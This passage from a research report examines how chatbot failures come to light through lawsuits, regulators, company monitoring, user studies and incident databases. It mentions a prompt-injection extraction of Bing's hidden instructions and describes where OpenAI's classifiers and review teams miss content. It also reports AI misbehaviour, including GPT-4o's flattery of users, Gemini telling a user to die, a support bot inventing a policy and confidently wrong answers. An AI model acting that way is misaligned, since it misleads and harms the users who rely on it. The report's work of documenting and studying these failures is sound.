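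In October, OpenAI called Wan's story heartbreaking and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. Wan had mostly used GPT-4o, which the company withdrew on 13 February, about a day after she died. The reply was accurate, but OpenAI was still offering the model when Wan asked it about her medication.

### Regulators and state attorneys general

Government bodies can demand records even when no victim has sued. Italy's data protection authority took action over the ChatGPT data leak of 2023. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer detailed questions without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent such orders to companies with companion chatbots. The public can learn from the answers only if the FTC publishes a report or uses them in a case.

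State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their own states, have gone further by suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

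The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight separate investigations. Some of their evidence was already public, such as the age rating on OpenAI's app and the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The suits may reveal more if they reach discovery. Nine state courts would then each decide which records to unseal, which improves the chance that some will become public.

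### Delay, selection and secrecy

Even the first public account of a failure can take months to emerge through the courts:

| Case | Failure or death | First public account in the legal record | Approximate delay | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | November 2022 | Ruling, February 2024 | 15 months | Tribunal found the airline liable |
| Character.AI | February 2024 | Complaint, October 2024 | 8 months | Settled without a finding |
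| ChatGPT, Raine | April 2025 | Complaint, August 2025 | 4½ months | Pending |
| ChatGPT, Wan | February 2026 | Complaint, October 2026 | 8 months | Pending |

In the three death cases, the delay covers only the time it took to make an allegation public, and testing the allegation in court takes far longer. Companies also change their products faster than courts decide cases. By the time a jury considers GPT-4o, it will have been out of service for many months or longer.

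Most people whom a chatbot harms will never sue. Somebody has to find the conversations, connect them to the harm and persuade a lawyer that the case is worth the cost. Relatives who cannot unlock a phone may never find the conversations. A person who received bad advice but suffered no serious loss has little to claim, and Moffatt's persistence over a few hundred dollars was unusual. But lawsuits can reveal harm to people whom American reporters might overlook. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes one of the San Francisco plaintiffs, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in Lebanon.

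Lawyers also influence which cases appear. Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought Garcia's suit and then asked the court to combine the ChatGPT cases. Families who read about one suit may contact the same lawyers about their own case. The rise from 12 coordinated cases to 33 therefore shows that more people are suing, but not that ChatGPT has become more dangerous. Estimates of how many users are at risk have to come from other evidence, such as the figures OpenAI has published on suicidal conversations.

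Litigation may also discourage companies from disclosing failures. The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's public explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update as evidence against the company, although it began releasing that update 13 days after Adam Raine died. The state attorneys general similarly cite OpenAI's own admissions about its autonomous agents. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less about a failure gives plaintiffs less to quote. Staying silent is also risky, because discovery may later show that the company knew about the failure and told nobody, but the risk is much smaller if the company can settle before the documents become public.

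## What companies knew and what they published

The records that plaintiffs try to obtain in court exist because chatbot companies monitor their own services. Two of the seventeen failures matter mainly for what that monitoring found. In March 2023 OpenAI investigated a data leak and told the public within four days that the leak was worse than users had realised. In June 2025 it banned the Tumbler Ridge account and told neither the police nor the public. Both cases involve OpenAI, as does most of the public evidence about monitoring, so they may not be typical of the industry.

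### How a provider detects trouble

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that score how likely a message is to belong to a category such as self-harm or violence. OpenAI said in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that its classifiers check text, images and audio in real time. To find child sexual abuse material, it also uses a classifier from the organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation.

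Someone has to decide how high a classifier's score must be to trigger review or blocking. A low threshold sends reviewers many harmless messages, while a high one lets dangerous messages through. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that it had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

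People review some of what the software finds. When users seem to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts, according to a company post quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). A ban on these grounds normally means an employee reviewed the account and decided to ban it on a particular date.

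A series of messages can be alarming even if each one looks harmless. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about risks that build up across conversations. In the company's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention, because a mistaken summary could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in a later conversation.

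Users also report problems through ratings and complaints, but they can only report what they notice. OpenAI has used AI models to review millions of conversations for bad behaviour by its chatbots. The models detected faults that users had described and others that showed only in a subtle shift of tone. Some appeared to be imperceptible to users. If these detections are correct, OpenAI can now find failures that no user could report, and the public will hear of them only if the company publishes them.

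All these methods depend on what the company decides to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes an OpenAI investigations team that was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, though its software may have been scoring such messages, as the Raines allege. OpenAI also failed to stop the flattering GPT-4o update because it had not tested for flattery.

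### The ChatGPT data leak, March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused some ChatGPT users to see the titles of other people's conversations. A user reported the fault almost seven hours later, at 7:50 a.m., according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline later that day.

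The company explained the cause in OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. ChatGPT used a program called Redis to keep a cache, a store of frequently needed user information that a server can read faster than the main database. The server communicated with Redis over a pool of shared connections, and a bug in the open-source software that managed those connections could mix up the replies. It worked like this, with two imaginary users:

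1. The server sends a request for Anna's account details over one of the connections.
2. It cancels the request before collecting the reply.
3. Redis sends the reply anyway, and it stays on the connection.
4. The server reuses the connection to ask for Ben's details and picks up Anna's instead.

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data, so Ben got an error message. If it was the type the server expected, Ben saw Anna's information. The bug occurred only when a request was cancelled at a specific moment, which was normally rare, but the change at 1 a.m. had caused a spike in cancellations.

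Users already knew that the bug had exposed conversation titles. OpenAI then discovered that it might also have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Plus was the paid version, and its subscribers were a fairly small group. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

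Another subscriber could see the payment data only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page during those nine hours. OpenAI therefore believed that other people had seen the details of very few subscribers. Its post did not give the number of people at risk, but the Italian decision gave a figure of 440 for Italy. OpenAI also acknowledged that some data might have leaked before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any cases.

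A subscriber who saw a stranger's conversation title could not discover the rest of the failure. OpenAI found it by comparing several sources of data, including its logs, and on 24 March it published its findings and contacted the people affected. This is the best disclosure among the seventeen cases because it covered the cause, the period, the type of data and the share of subscribers at risk. However, OpenAI mentioned the open-source bug in the first sentence and its own server change near the end. The Italian regulator blamed a configuration problem in OpenAI's systems and errors in a few lines of code.

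This speed was partly a legal requirement. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify the competent regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI, which was about to open an Irish subsidiary, notified the Irish regulator on 23 March. It said it had assumed in good faith that the regulator would pass the information to other countries.

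The Italian regulator, which had opened its inquiry after reading press reports, rejected this explanation. Under the one-stop-shop system, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such base when the leak happened, so the regulator concluded that OpenAI should have notified every national authority whose residents were affected. On 30 March 2023 Italy temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The regulator lifted the restriction in April on condition that OpenAI made a series of changes.

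In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The missed notification was one of five violations. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) highlighted others concerning the legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and the company's failure to inform users properly. The fine is therefore a poor measure of what it costs a company to notify the wrong regulator.

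OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) reasoned that Ireland had become OpenAI's lead regulator on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, so Italy should have handed the case over. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the notification rule in 2023. That question now falls to the Irish regulator, at least in principle, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) pointed out.

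Garante Privacy has temporarily removed the decision from its website. The annulment cancels the penalty but does not make the decision's timeline less reliable, since much of it came from OpenAI's own submissions.

### The Tumbler Ridge account, 2025–26

Over several days in June 2025, the future attacker described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some OpenAI employees took the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it, The Standard reported.

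After the killings on 10 February 2026, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about the account. The public found out roughly ten days after the attack, from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). A company can reasonably stay quiet for a few days while the police investigate. Because the newspaper published first, nobody can tell whether OpenAI would later have made its own announcement.

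OpenAI has described its threshold for telling the police in two ways. After the attack, it said the account had not shown a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm to others. In the earlier post that CP24 quoted, it said it might refer a case that involved "an imminent threat". A detailed plan to attack a school next year could be credible without being imminent, so it would meet the threshold under the first description but not the second. The word "might" also left the company free not to refer a case that met the threshold.

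Privacy is a good reason to set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel, playing a game or venting after an argument. Suppose a company flags 10,000 users in a year, of whom ten are planning an attack. If it reports everyone, the police receive the private conversations of 9,990 people who were not planning one. If reviewers narrow the list to 500 people, including eight of the ten, the company exposes only 492 innocent users but misses two attackers. Users who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop discussing violent thoughts that they want help with.

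This argument is weaker for the Tumbler Ridge account than for flagged accounts in general. A high threshold is meant to narrow down the flagged accounts, and this one had already been through much of that narrowing because employees had debated it.

The police also had information that OpenAI presumably lacked. According to CP24, officers had dealt with the attacker several times before the shooting and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. They would already have had reason to take a report from OpenAI seriously. The report might still not have prevented the attack, since the police had not been able to prevent it with what they knew.

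Without revealing anybody's conversations, OpenAI could have published quarterly totals in 2025, such as how many accounts it had banned for violent content, how many it had considered reporting and how many it had reported. The public could then have debated the threshold for reporting before a case like this one occurred.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. *Our commitment to community safety* describes more flexible criteria for cases in which a user does not state a target, a method and a time, with experts assessing the difficult ones. This makes sense because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot all three. The change will probably also lead to more reports about harmless people, and it gives reviewers more cases that need careful judgement.

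### The people who read the conversations

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who have to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman the article calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If software flags 1,000 conversations a day and the team can read 800, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After a month there are 6,000 unread conversations, and a newly flagged one waits more than a week. A team can read the most urgent cases first, but it relies on classifiers to rank them, and OpenAI has admitted that these sometimes underestimate severity.

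A backlog also makes it harder to say what a company knew. If a warning is waiting in a queue, the company has the information but no employee has seen it. Its executives could truthfully say that nobody knew about the user, even though they had decided how many reviewers to hire.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people were also reading users' ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that these conversations could include sensitive personal information. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that privacy prevents it from employing more safety reviewers.

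Reading conversations for safety review is more intrusive than reading them for training, however. OpenAI told the Italian regulator that before it used conversations for training, it separated them from the user's account and filtered out personal identifiers. A safety reviewer may need to know whose account it is, because the police cannot act on a warning about an unidentified user. Cox's report suggests that private details can remain after the name is removed, but a stranger who reads about an unnamed person's illness is still less of a threat to that person than one who can report them to the police.

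### OpenAI's mental-health figures, October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI volunteered an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this share to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated that another 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot, and that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

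No outsider could have produced these numbers. They put the lawsuits in context by showing that suicidal conversations, though a tiny share of ChatGPT's use, were a routine part of running it.

OpenAI cautioned that the estimates were rough and that the categories overlapped, so adding the three figures would count some people more than once. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would be a worse mistake, because someone who is suicidal one week may well be suicidal the next.

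Detection errors also matter a great deal when the condition is so rare. Suppose that 0.10% of users really discussed suicidal plans, and that OpenAI's method found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The total would be 0.15%, and a third of the 1.2 million people would be false alarms. A method that missed indirect messages would make the figure too low. Sources also described the category differently: The Decoder referred to indicators of suicide or self-harm, while Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* referred to users who expressed suicidal intent, which is narrower.

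Nor does the estimate show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many people presumably turn to it because they are already in distress.

OpenAI included the estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an announcement about improvements. The company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. If that is right, 20–35% of those responses remained. Even a 1% failure rate among the 1.2 million people would mean poor answers for 12,000 people a week.

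The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part. The Raines had sued two months earlier, and reporters had spent much of 2025 describing users with delusions. The company may also have been unable to publish such an estimate much sooner, because its investigators had not been looking for distress. Any system of voluntary disclosure has this weakness, since companies have nothing to disclose about problems they don't measure.

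### Why a company might tell or stay silent

Whether a company discloses a failure depends partly on how likely it is to be found out. If disclosure would cost $10 million in lost business and legal claims, and exposure after a period of silence would cost $40 million, silence is cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. Executives may also disclose because they think it is right, but the calculation helps explain why OpenAI behaved so differently in 2023 and 2025.

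In March 2023 OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because users had already seen strangers' conversation titles and some subscribers had received emails with other people's card details. In June 2025 only OpenAI's staff and the user knew why the company had banned the account, and the user was unlikely to complain publicly. Exposure became much more likely after the attack, when the RCMP began examining electronic devices and online activity.

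Disclosure can increase a company's legal risk. When the Italian regulator opened its case over the data leak, it argued that OpenAI had in effect admitted a high risk by notifying the affected users, since the GDPR requires companies to notify users only when the risk is high. OpenAI said it had judged the risk to be low and notified them voluntarily. The regulator's inference was understandable, but it gives other companies a reason to tell their users nothing until the law clearly requires it.

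Liability can even discourage companies from looking for problems. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely heavily on OpenAI having found the account, and a company with poor monitoring would have had no staff debate for plaintiffs to cite. A court might consider poor monitoring negligent, but that is often harder for a family to prove than a decision that employees discussed at the time.

Privacy is a sound reason not to publish an individual's conversations, though it can also be a convenient one for the company. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it answered the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI promised to handle such cases with transparency and noted that they involved private information that required sensitivity. Sealing the transcript in that case protected a dead teenager's privacy, but it also prevented the public from reading the chatbot's replies. Privacy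 would not justify withholding totals, which can be published without revealing anyone's conversations, as OpenAI did with its mental-health figures.

Disclosing a failure can help a company's reputation if the company also has good news to report. OpenAI had patched the bug before it described the payment leak, and it published the mental-health estimate alongside claims that its chatbot's responses had improved. It had no comparable improvement to announce about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. Meta, likewise, did not publicise its rules on romantic chats with children until Reuters asked about them. Companies seem to find it easiest to disclose failures they have already fixed, but users most need to know about those that can still hurt them.

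Competition can both discourage and encourage disclosure. The first company to publish a figure on suicidal users attracts headlines about a problem that other popular chatbots probably share, and a rival that publishes nothing may look safer. But the first company can also choose the definitions and present itself as responsible. If every large provider had to publish the same measure, calculated in the same way, disclosure would no longer put any of them at a disadvantage.

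Much of the risk of exposure comes from employees. Like the Journal's article on Tumbler Ridge, Cox's report on the people who read users' chats relied on inside information. In September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after disappointing safety tests. Companies can make leaks less likely by restricting access to documents and disciplining staff. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the departure of three researchers who, OpenAI said, had broken its rules for handling such information. Even if their departure had nothing to do with chatbot failures, it could make colleagues who know about such failures more reluctant to talk to reporters.

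## What the cases show together and what they cannot show

In sixteen of the seventeen cases, someone outside the company published the failure first. The exception is the 2023 data leak, though users had seen other people's conversation titles before OpenAI revealed that payment details were at risk. In the table, "or" marks a coding that could reasonably go either way. For New York, "company" means the city government.

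| Case | First observer | First publisher | What the company already had | Disclosure lag | Facts only the company could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | User in India, or testers | Same user, or testers | Complaint on its own forum | 12 weeks, or days | What its earlier trials had shown |
| Gemini's threat | Student | His sister | Nothing known | None known | How many similar messages Gemini sent |
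| GPT-4o sycophancy | Users, or OpenAI's testers | Users | Testers' vague unease | About 2 days, or longer | Training changes and test results (published) |
| Grok, May 2025 | X users | X users | Unknown | Unknown | Who changed its instructions, if anyone did |
| Grok, July 2025 | X users, or xAI | X users | Possibly its own observations that day | Hours at most | Faulty instructions and how long they were live (published) |
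| New York City's chatbot | Reporters, or a business owner | The Markup and THE CITY | Unknown | Unknown | Full test results |
| Searchable ChatGPT conversations | Fast Company | Fast Company | Knowledge that ticked chats were searchable | Unknown, perhaps months | How many people ticked the box |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Meta's staff | Reuters | The rules and staff objections | About 17 months | How many children had romantic chats |
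| Reports of delusions | Users or relatives | Reporters | Unknown | Unknown | How many users were affected |
| ChatGPT and teenage personas | Researchers | Researchers | General awareness of risks to teenagers | Unknown | How many real teenagers got such advice |
| Assistants misreporting news | Broadcasters | Broadcasters | Unknown | Unknown | How many everyday answers were wrong |
| Grok's sexualised images | People on X | People on X | The requests and images | Unknown | How many people the images showed |
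| Air Canada | Passenger | Tribunal | His complaint and screenshot | About 12 months | How many others got the same answer |
| Character.AI death lawsuit | Mother | Mother, in court | Unknown | Unknown | What staff knew of the conversations |
| ChatGPT death lawsuit | Parents, or OpenAI's software | Parents, in court | Automated flags, allegedly | Unknown | When the software flagged the messages |
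| ChatGPT data leak | User | OpenAI, for payment data | Its logs | Up to 4 days | Who was at risk (published) |
| Tumbler Ridge account | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal | The account and a staff debate | About 8 months | What the conversations contained |

### Patterns that survive recoding

Some of these codings are uncertain. xAI gave two accounts of how it learned about Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. On the day of the posts, it wrote that it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Later that week, it said it had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of the posts and started investigating immediately, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Users were the first to notice the posts in the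 first account, but xAI's staff may have been in the second.

The date when Bing's failure was first observed depends on what counts as the failure. The OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) treats Kevin Liu's extraction of the hidden instructions as the incident, which puts the first observation in February 2023. The hostile replies go back to Deepa Gupta's complaint the previous November. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix such replies, which would mean it knew about them well before the launch. But the Microsoft spokesperson Bloomberg quoted said only that earlier testing had informed the new version, which doesn't establish that anyone had acted on the complaints.

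Users or people close to them were the first to notice the failure in at least eight cases, and in twelve if every doubtful case is coded that way. Five to seven of those cases are not among the ones that users made public. The person who noticed a failure often needed someone else to publicise it, such as the tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case.

The longest known lags, at Meta, Air Canada and OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, all involved evidence that very few outsiders could see. When many users saw the failure at once, the public knew within days. Bing fits this pattern whichever of its two lags is used. The GPT-4o lag would be longer if counted from the testers' unease, but probably still well short of eight months, because OpenAI had released five major updates to that model in about a year. The Meta case is less certain because its staff objected in early 2024 to plans for romantic chatbots,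 not necessarily to the exact rules that Reuters later published. Without Meta, only two of the long lags remain.

These cases do not support the claim that companies usually knew first. Employees definitely knew of the specific failure before the public did in four cases: Meta, Air Canada, Tumbler Ridge and the payment data. Counting general awareness, vague unease, alleged software flags and a forum complaint, which Microsoft's representative did not understand, brings the total to ten. In the other seven cases, there is no good evidence either way.

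In all seventeen cases, the company held records that could settle a question outsiders could not, and in eight the missing fact was how many people or answers were affected. A company that supplies such a number also chooses what to count. In May 2024, people shared absurd answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search, including a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. In *AI Overviews*, Google reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. Only Google could have calculated that rate, but it covers harmful or obscene material, not every wrong answer. Google also said that many of the shared screenshots were fake, including some about depression, a claim outsiders would also struggle to check.

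### Why the number of cases per route is not a frequency

Users account for five of the seventeen cases and companies for two because the selection aimed to cover every route. More user cases would be easy to find. In January 2024, a customer posted screenshots of the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swearing at him, which the company blamed on a system update, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. In April 2025, a user of the programming tool Cursor posted about a login policy that its support chatbot had invented (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Adding those two and AI Overviews would raise the users' share from 29% to 40% without any change in the chatbots themselves.

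The same selection rule explains why outsiders were the first to publish almost all the failures. Fifteen of the seventeen cases are in the table because an outsider played the main part.

A random sample of published failures would remove that bias but still leave out the unpublished ones. Suppose that in one year companies notice 600 failures and publish 12 of them (2%), while users notice 100 others, of which 30 (30%) become public. The public record then contains 42 failures, 71% of them noticed by users, although companies noticed six times as many overall.

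Nobody could calculate the true totals from the 42 cases. The 12 failures that companies published might be 2% of a total of 600 or 60% of a total of 20.

Changes over time can mislead in the same way. If a new law made companies publish 10% of the failures they noticed, they would publish 60. The public total would rise from 42 to 90, and the companies' share of it from 29% to 67%, even though chatbots were no worse and companies were no better at noticing failures.

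The known disclosure lags are also biased, and are likely to be shorter than lags in general. A company that noticed a failure in 2024 and still hasn't told anyone already has a longer lag than Meta's, but it cannot appear in the table.

### Failures that users do not signal

The invented example also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection whose users got free ChatGPT access in return for letting researchers release their chats without identifying details. The sample left out explicit and adversarial conversations, so it is a poor guide to some of the most dangerous ones.

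The study sorted failures into three groups:

- **Visible:** the user reacted, for instance by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request.
- **Invisible:** something went wrong, but the user didn't catch it or react.
- **Mixed:** the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

About 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Of those, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed.

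The study counted any answer that was wrong, inadequate or off target, so the 63% figure does not measure harm. One common type was the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a question the user had not asked. Another was the "confidence trap", in which the chatbot is confidently wrong and the user believes it. Air Canada's answer about bereavement fares fits that description, but most of the examples in WildChat probably harmed the user much less.

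Users may have noticed some of the failures counted as "invisible". In the most common type, the "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they needed, and some of those users may have known that the answer was bad. In addition, 63% of all the conversations had only one message from the user, which left almost no chance to object. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The 79% is best read as an estimate of what a company would miss if it searched its logs only for complaints.

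Three AI models tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the conversation using only a short report of those tags. In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when they worked from the reports, compared with 86% when they worked from the conversations directly.

That agreement is limited evidence that the labels are right, because two models reading the same short report are likely to reach the same conclusion even if the report is wrong. The models agreed much less about some of the underlying tags. For factual errors, their Cohen's kappa was 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Potts and Sudhof read conversations themselves while developing the categories, but their agreement figures compare AI models with each other, not with people. Even if half of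 the 49,368 invisible failures were labelling mistakes, the rest would still outnumber the 7,632 visible ones by about three to one.

To check whether the results were out of date, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

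WildChat's users may not be typical. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they gave feedback more often than people in another collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison covered only about a hundred conversations, but it suggests that users elsewhere may complain even less. A viral prompt for Midjourney, an image generator, may also have distorted the failure rate, since it seems to have worked badly. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up study of 26,958 WildChat conversations, found versions of the prompt in 4,335 of them. The follow-up removed those conversations from its main results, but the first study, which overlaps with the period when the prompt was popular, does not list them among its exclusions.

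The follow-up also found that 59% of failures were visible among the most skilled users, compared with 12% among the least skilled. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the AI annotator counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill, and passively accepting them as a sign of a lack of skill. A user who complained was therefore more likely to be classed as skilled. But if the gap is even partly real, public complaints under-represent beginners' problems.

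Users can't notice some failures because they don't know the rule the chatbot has broken. *EduWild* (2026) covers 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up with their own instructions. Failures to follow the teacher's workflow or limits outnumbered incorrect content. A learner may be pleased when the chatbot gives away an answer too early, and only someone who knows the teacher's instructions can tell that it has failed.

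### Faults that monitoring software catches

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in the company's generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In its other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. These people included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so neither figure is the share that users found.

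The services were new, which partly explains the difference. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

Most of these incidents were service faults, not harmful answers. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, such as a customised model that did not go live, and 14.5% involved invalid output. The invalid output group includes malfunctions of the filters meant to block harmful content. These malfunctions made up 3.8% of the total and are the closest match to the failures in the seventeen cases.

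A monitor can easily detect that a service has stopped working. One Microsoft monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a landlord to refuse housing vouchers, the call still registers as a success because the answer arrived on time. To detect that failure, the monitor would have to check the answer against housing law. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify and report invalid output.

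*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study at Microsoft, found that monitors detected 115 of 156 serious incidents, or 74%, between April and June 2025. This does not show that monitoring had improved since the earlier study, because the later one covered only serious incidents on one platform. All 156 incidents came with an error code. The message that told Vidhay Reddy to die presumably came with none, so even a monitor that caught every incident with an error code would have missed it.

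### What each route tends to miss

Users are good at spotting shocking or obviously absurd answers, but they tend to miss plausible errors, breaches of rules they have never seen, and flattery they enjoy. Journalists can investigate subtler failures, but they are likely to miss small errors scattered across many private conversations.

Outside researchers can measure that kind of error if they think to test for it. Their tests are weakest on failures that develop over months in a real person's life, because a made-up teenager has no history with the chatbot and nothing at stake. Courts can obtain those long histories, but they tend to miss harm that is too small to sue over or too hard to trace to a chatbot.

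Companies are likely to miss harms they haven't defined. When a company finds a failure in private conversations and can keep it to itself, the public is unlikely to learn about it.

A small, plausible and common error could go unnoticed by every route. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 10,000 passengers a wrong answer about baggage, and each loses $20, for a total of $200,000. Most would blame themselves or the airline's rules, and hardly any would sue. No error code would appear, and a reporter would have no striking example to publish. The airline could find the mistake by checking a sample of the chatbot's answers against its baggage rules.

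## What incident databases record

The main general incident databases are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes all three as collections of incidents that the news media have reported, so a failure that no journalist has covered has little chance of appearing in any of them. Incident databases hold thousands of entries, but this reliance on news coverage limits how well they can show whether the seventeen cases are typical.

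### How an incident becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on people sending in links, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or does not belong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Most contributors came across an article and sent it in, though some set up keyword alerts. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of submitters had each sent hundreds of reports, while most had sent only one. The busiest submitters were current or former editors.

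The OECD monitor automatically takes groups of articles about the same event from a news service and uses language models to sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. The monitor compares articles over a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an old event can become a new entry. The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI made news in August, October and November 2025, and each round of coverage could have created another entry. The monitor also picks up general stories about a type of harm rather than a single incident.

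| Database | How it finds incidents | Who decides what goes in | Main labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | Alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, plus optional categories of harm and cause |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources, including submissions | Human editors | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Language models | Harm, severity, people affected and location |

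The labels for the last two come from a comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). Many incidents in the AI Incident Database lack the optional categories. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues reported that annotators had applied the detailed harm categories to 214 and the technical causes to 188.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three collections as they stood in early September 2026:

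1. They joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or a link to the same article.
2. For OECD events that neither of the other two covered, a language model checked whether harm had actually occurred and whether AI had contributed to it.
3. Software grouped records that had similar wording and fell within 45 days of each other.
4. A language model decided which records in each group described the same incident. If it was unsure, it kept them apart, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong one erases an incident.

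This produced 9,001 incidents since January 2016, with 2,872 from the two human-edited databases and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The OECD figure is a third lower than the number of incidents Mengesha and colleagues found in the monitor some months earlier. The missing entries were duplicates, appeared in another database or failed the harm check. Some duplicates probably remain because of the rule for doubtful cases.

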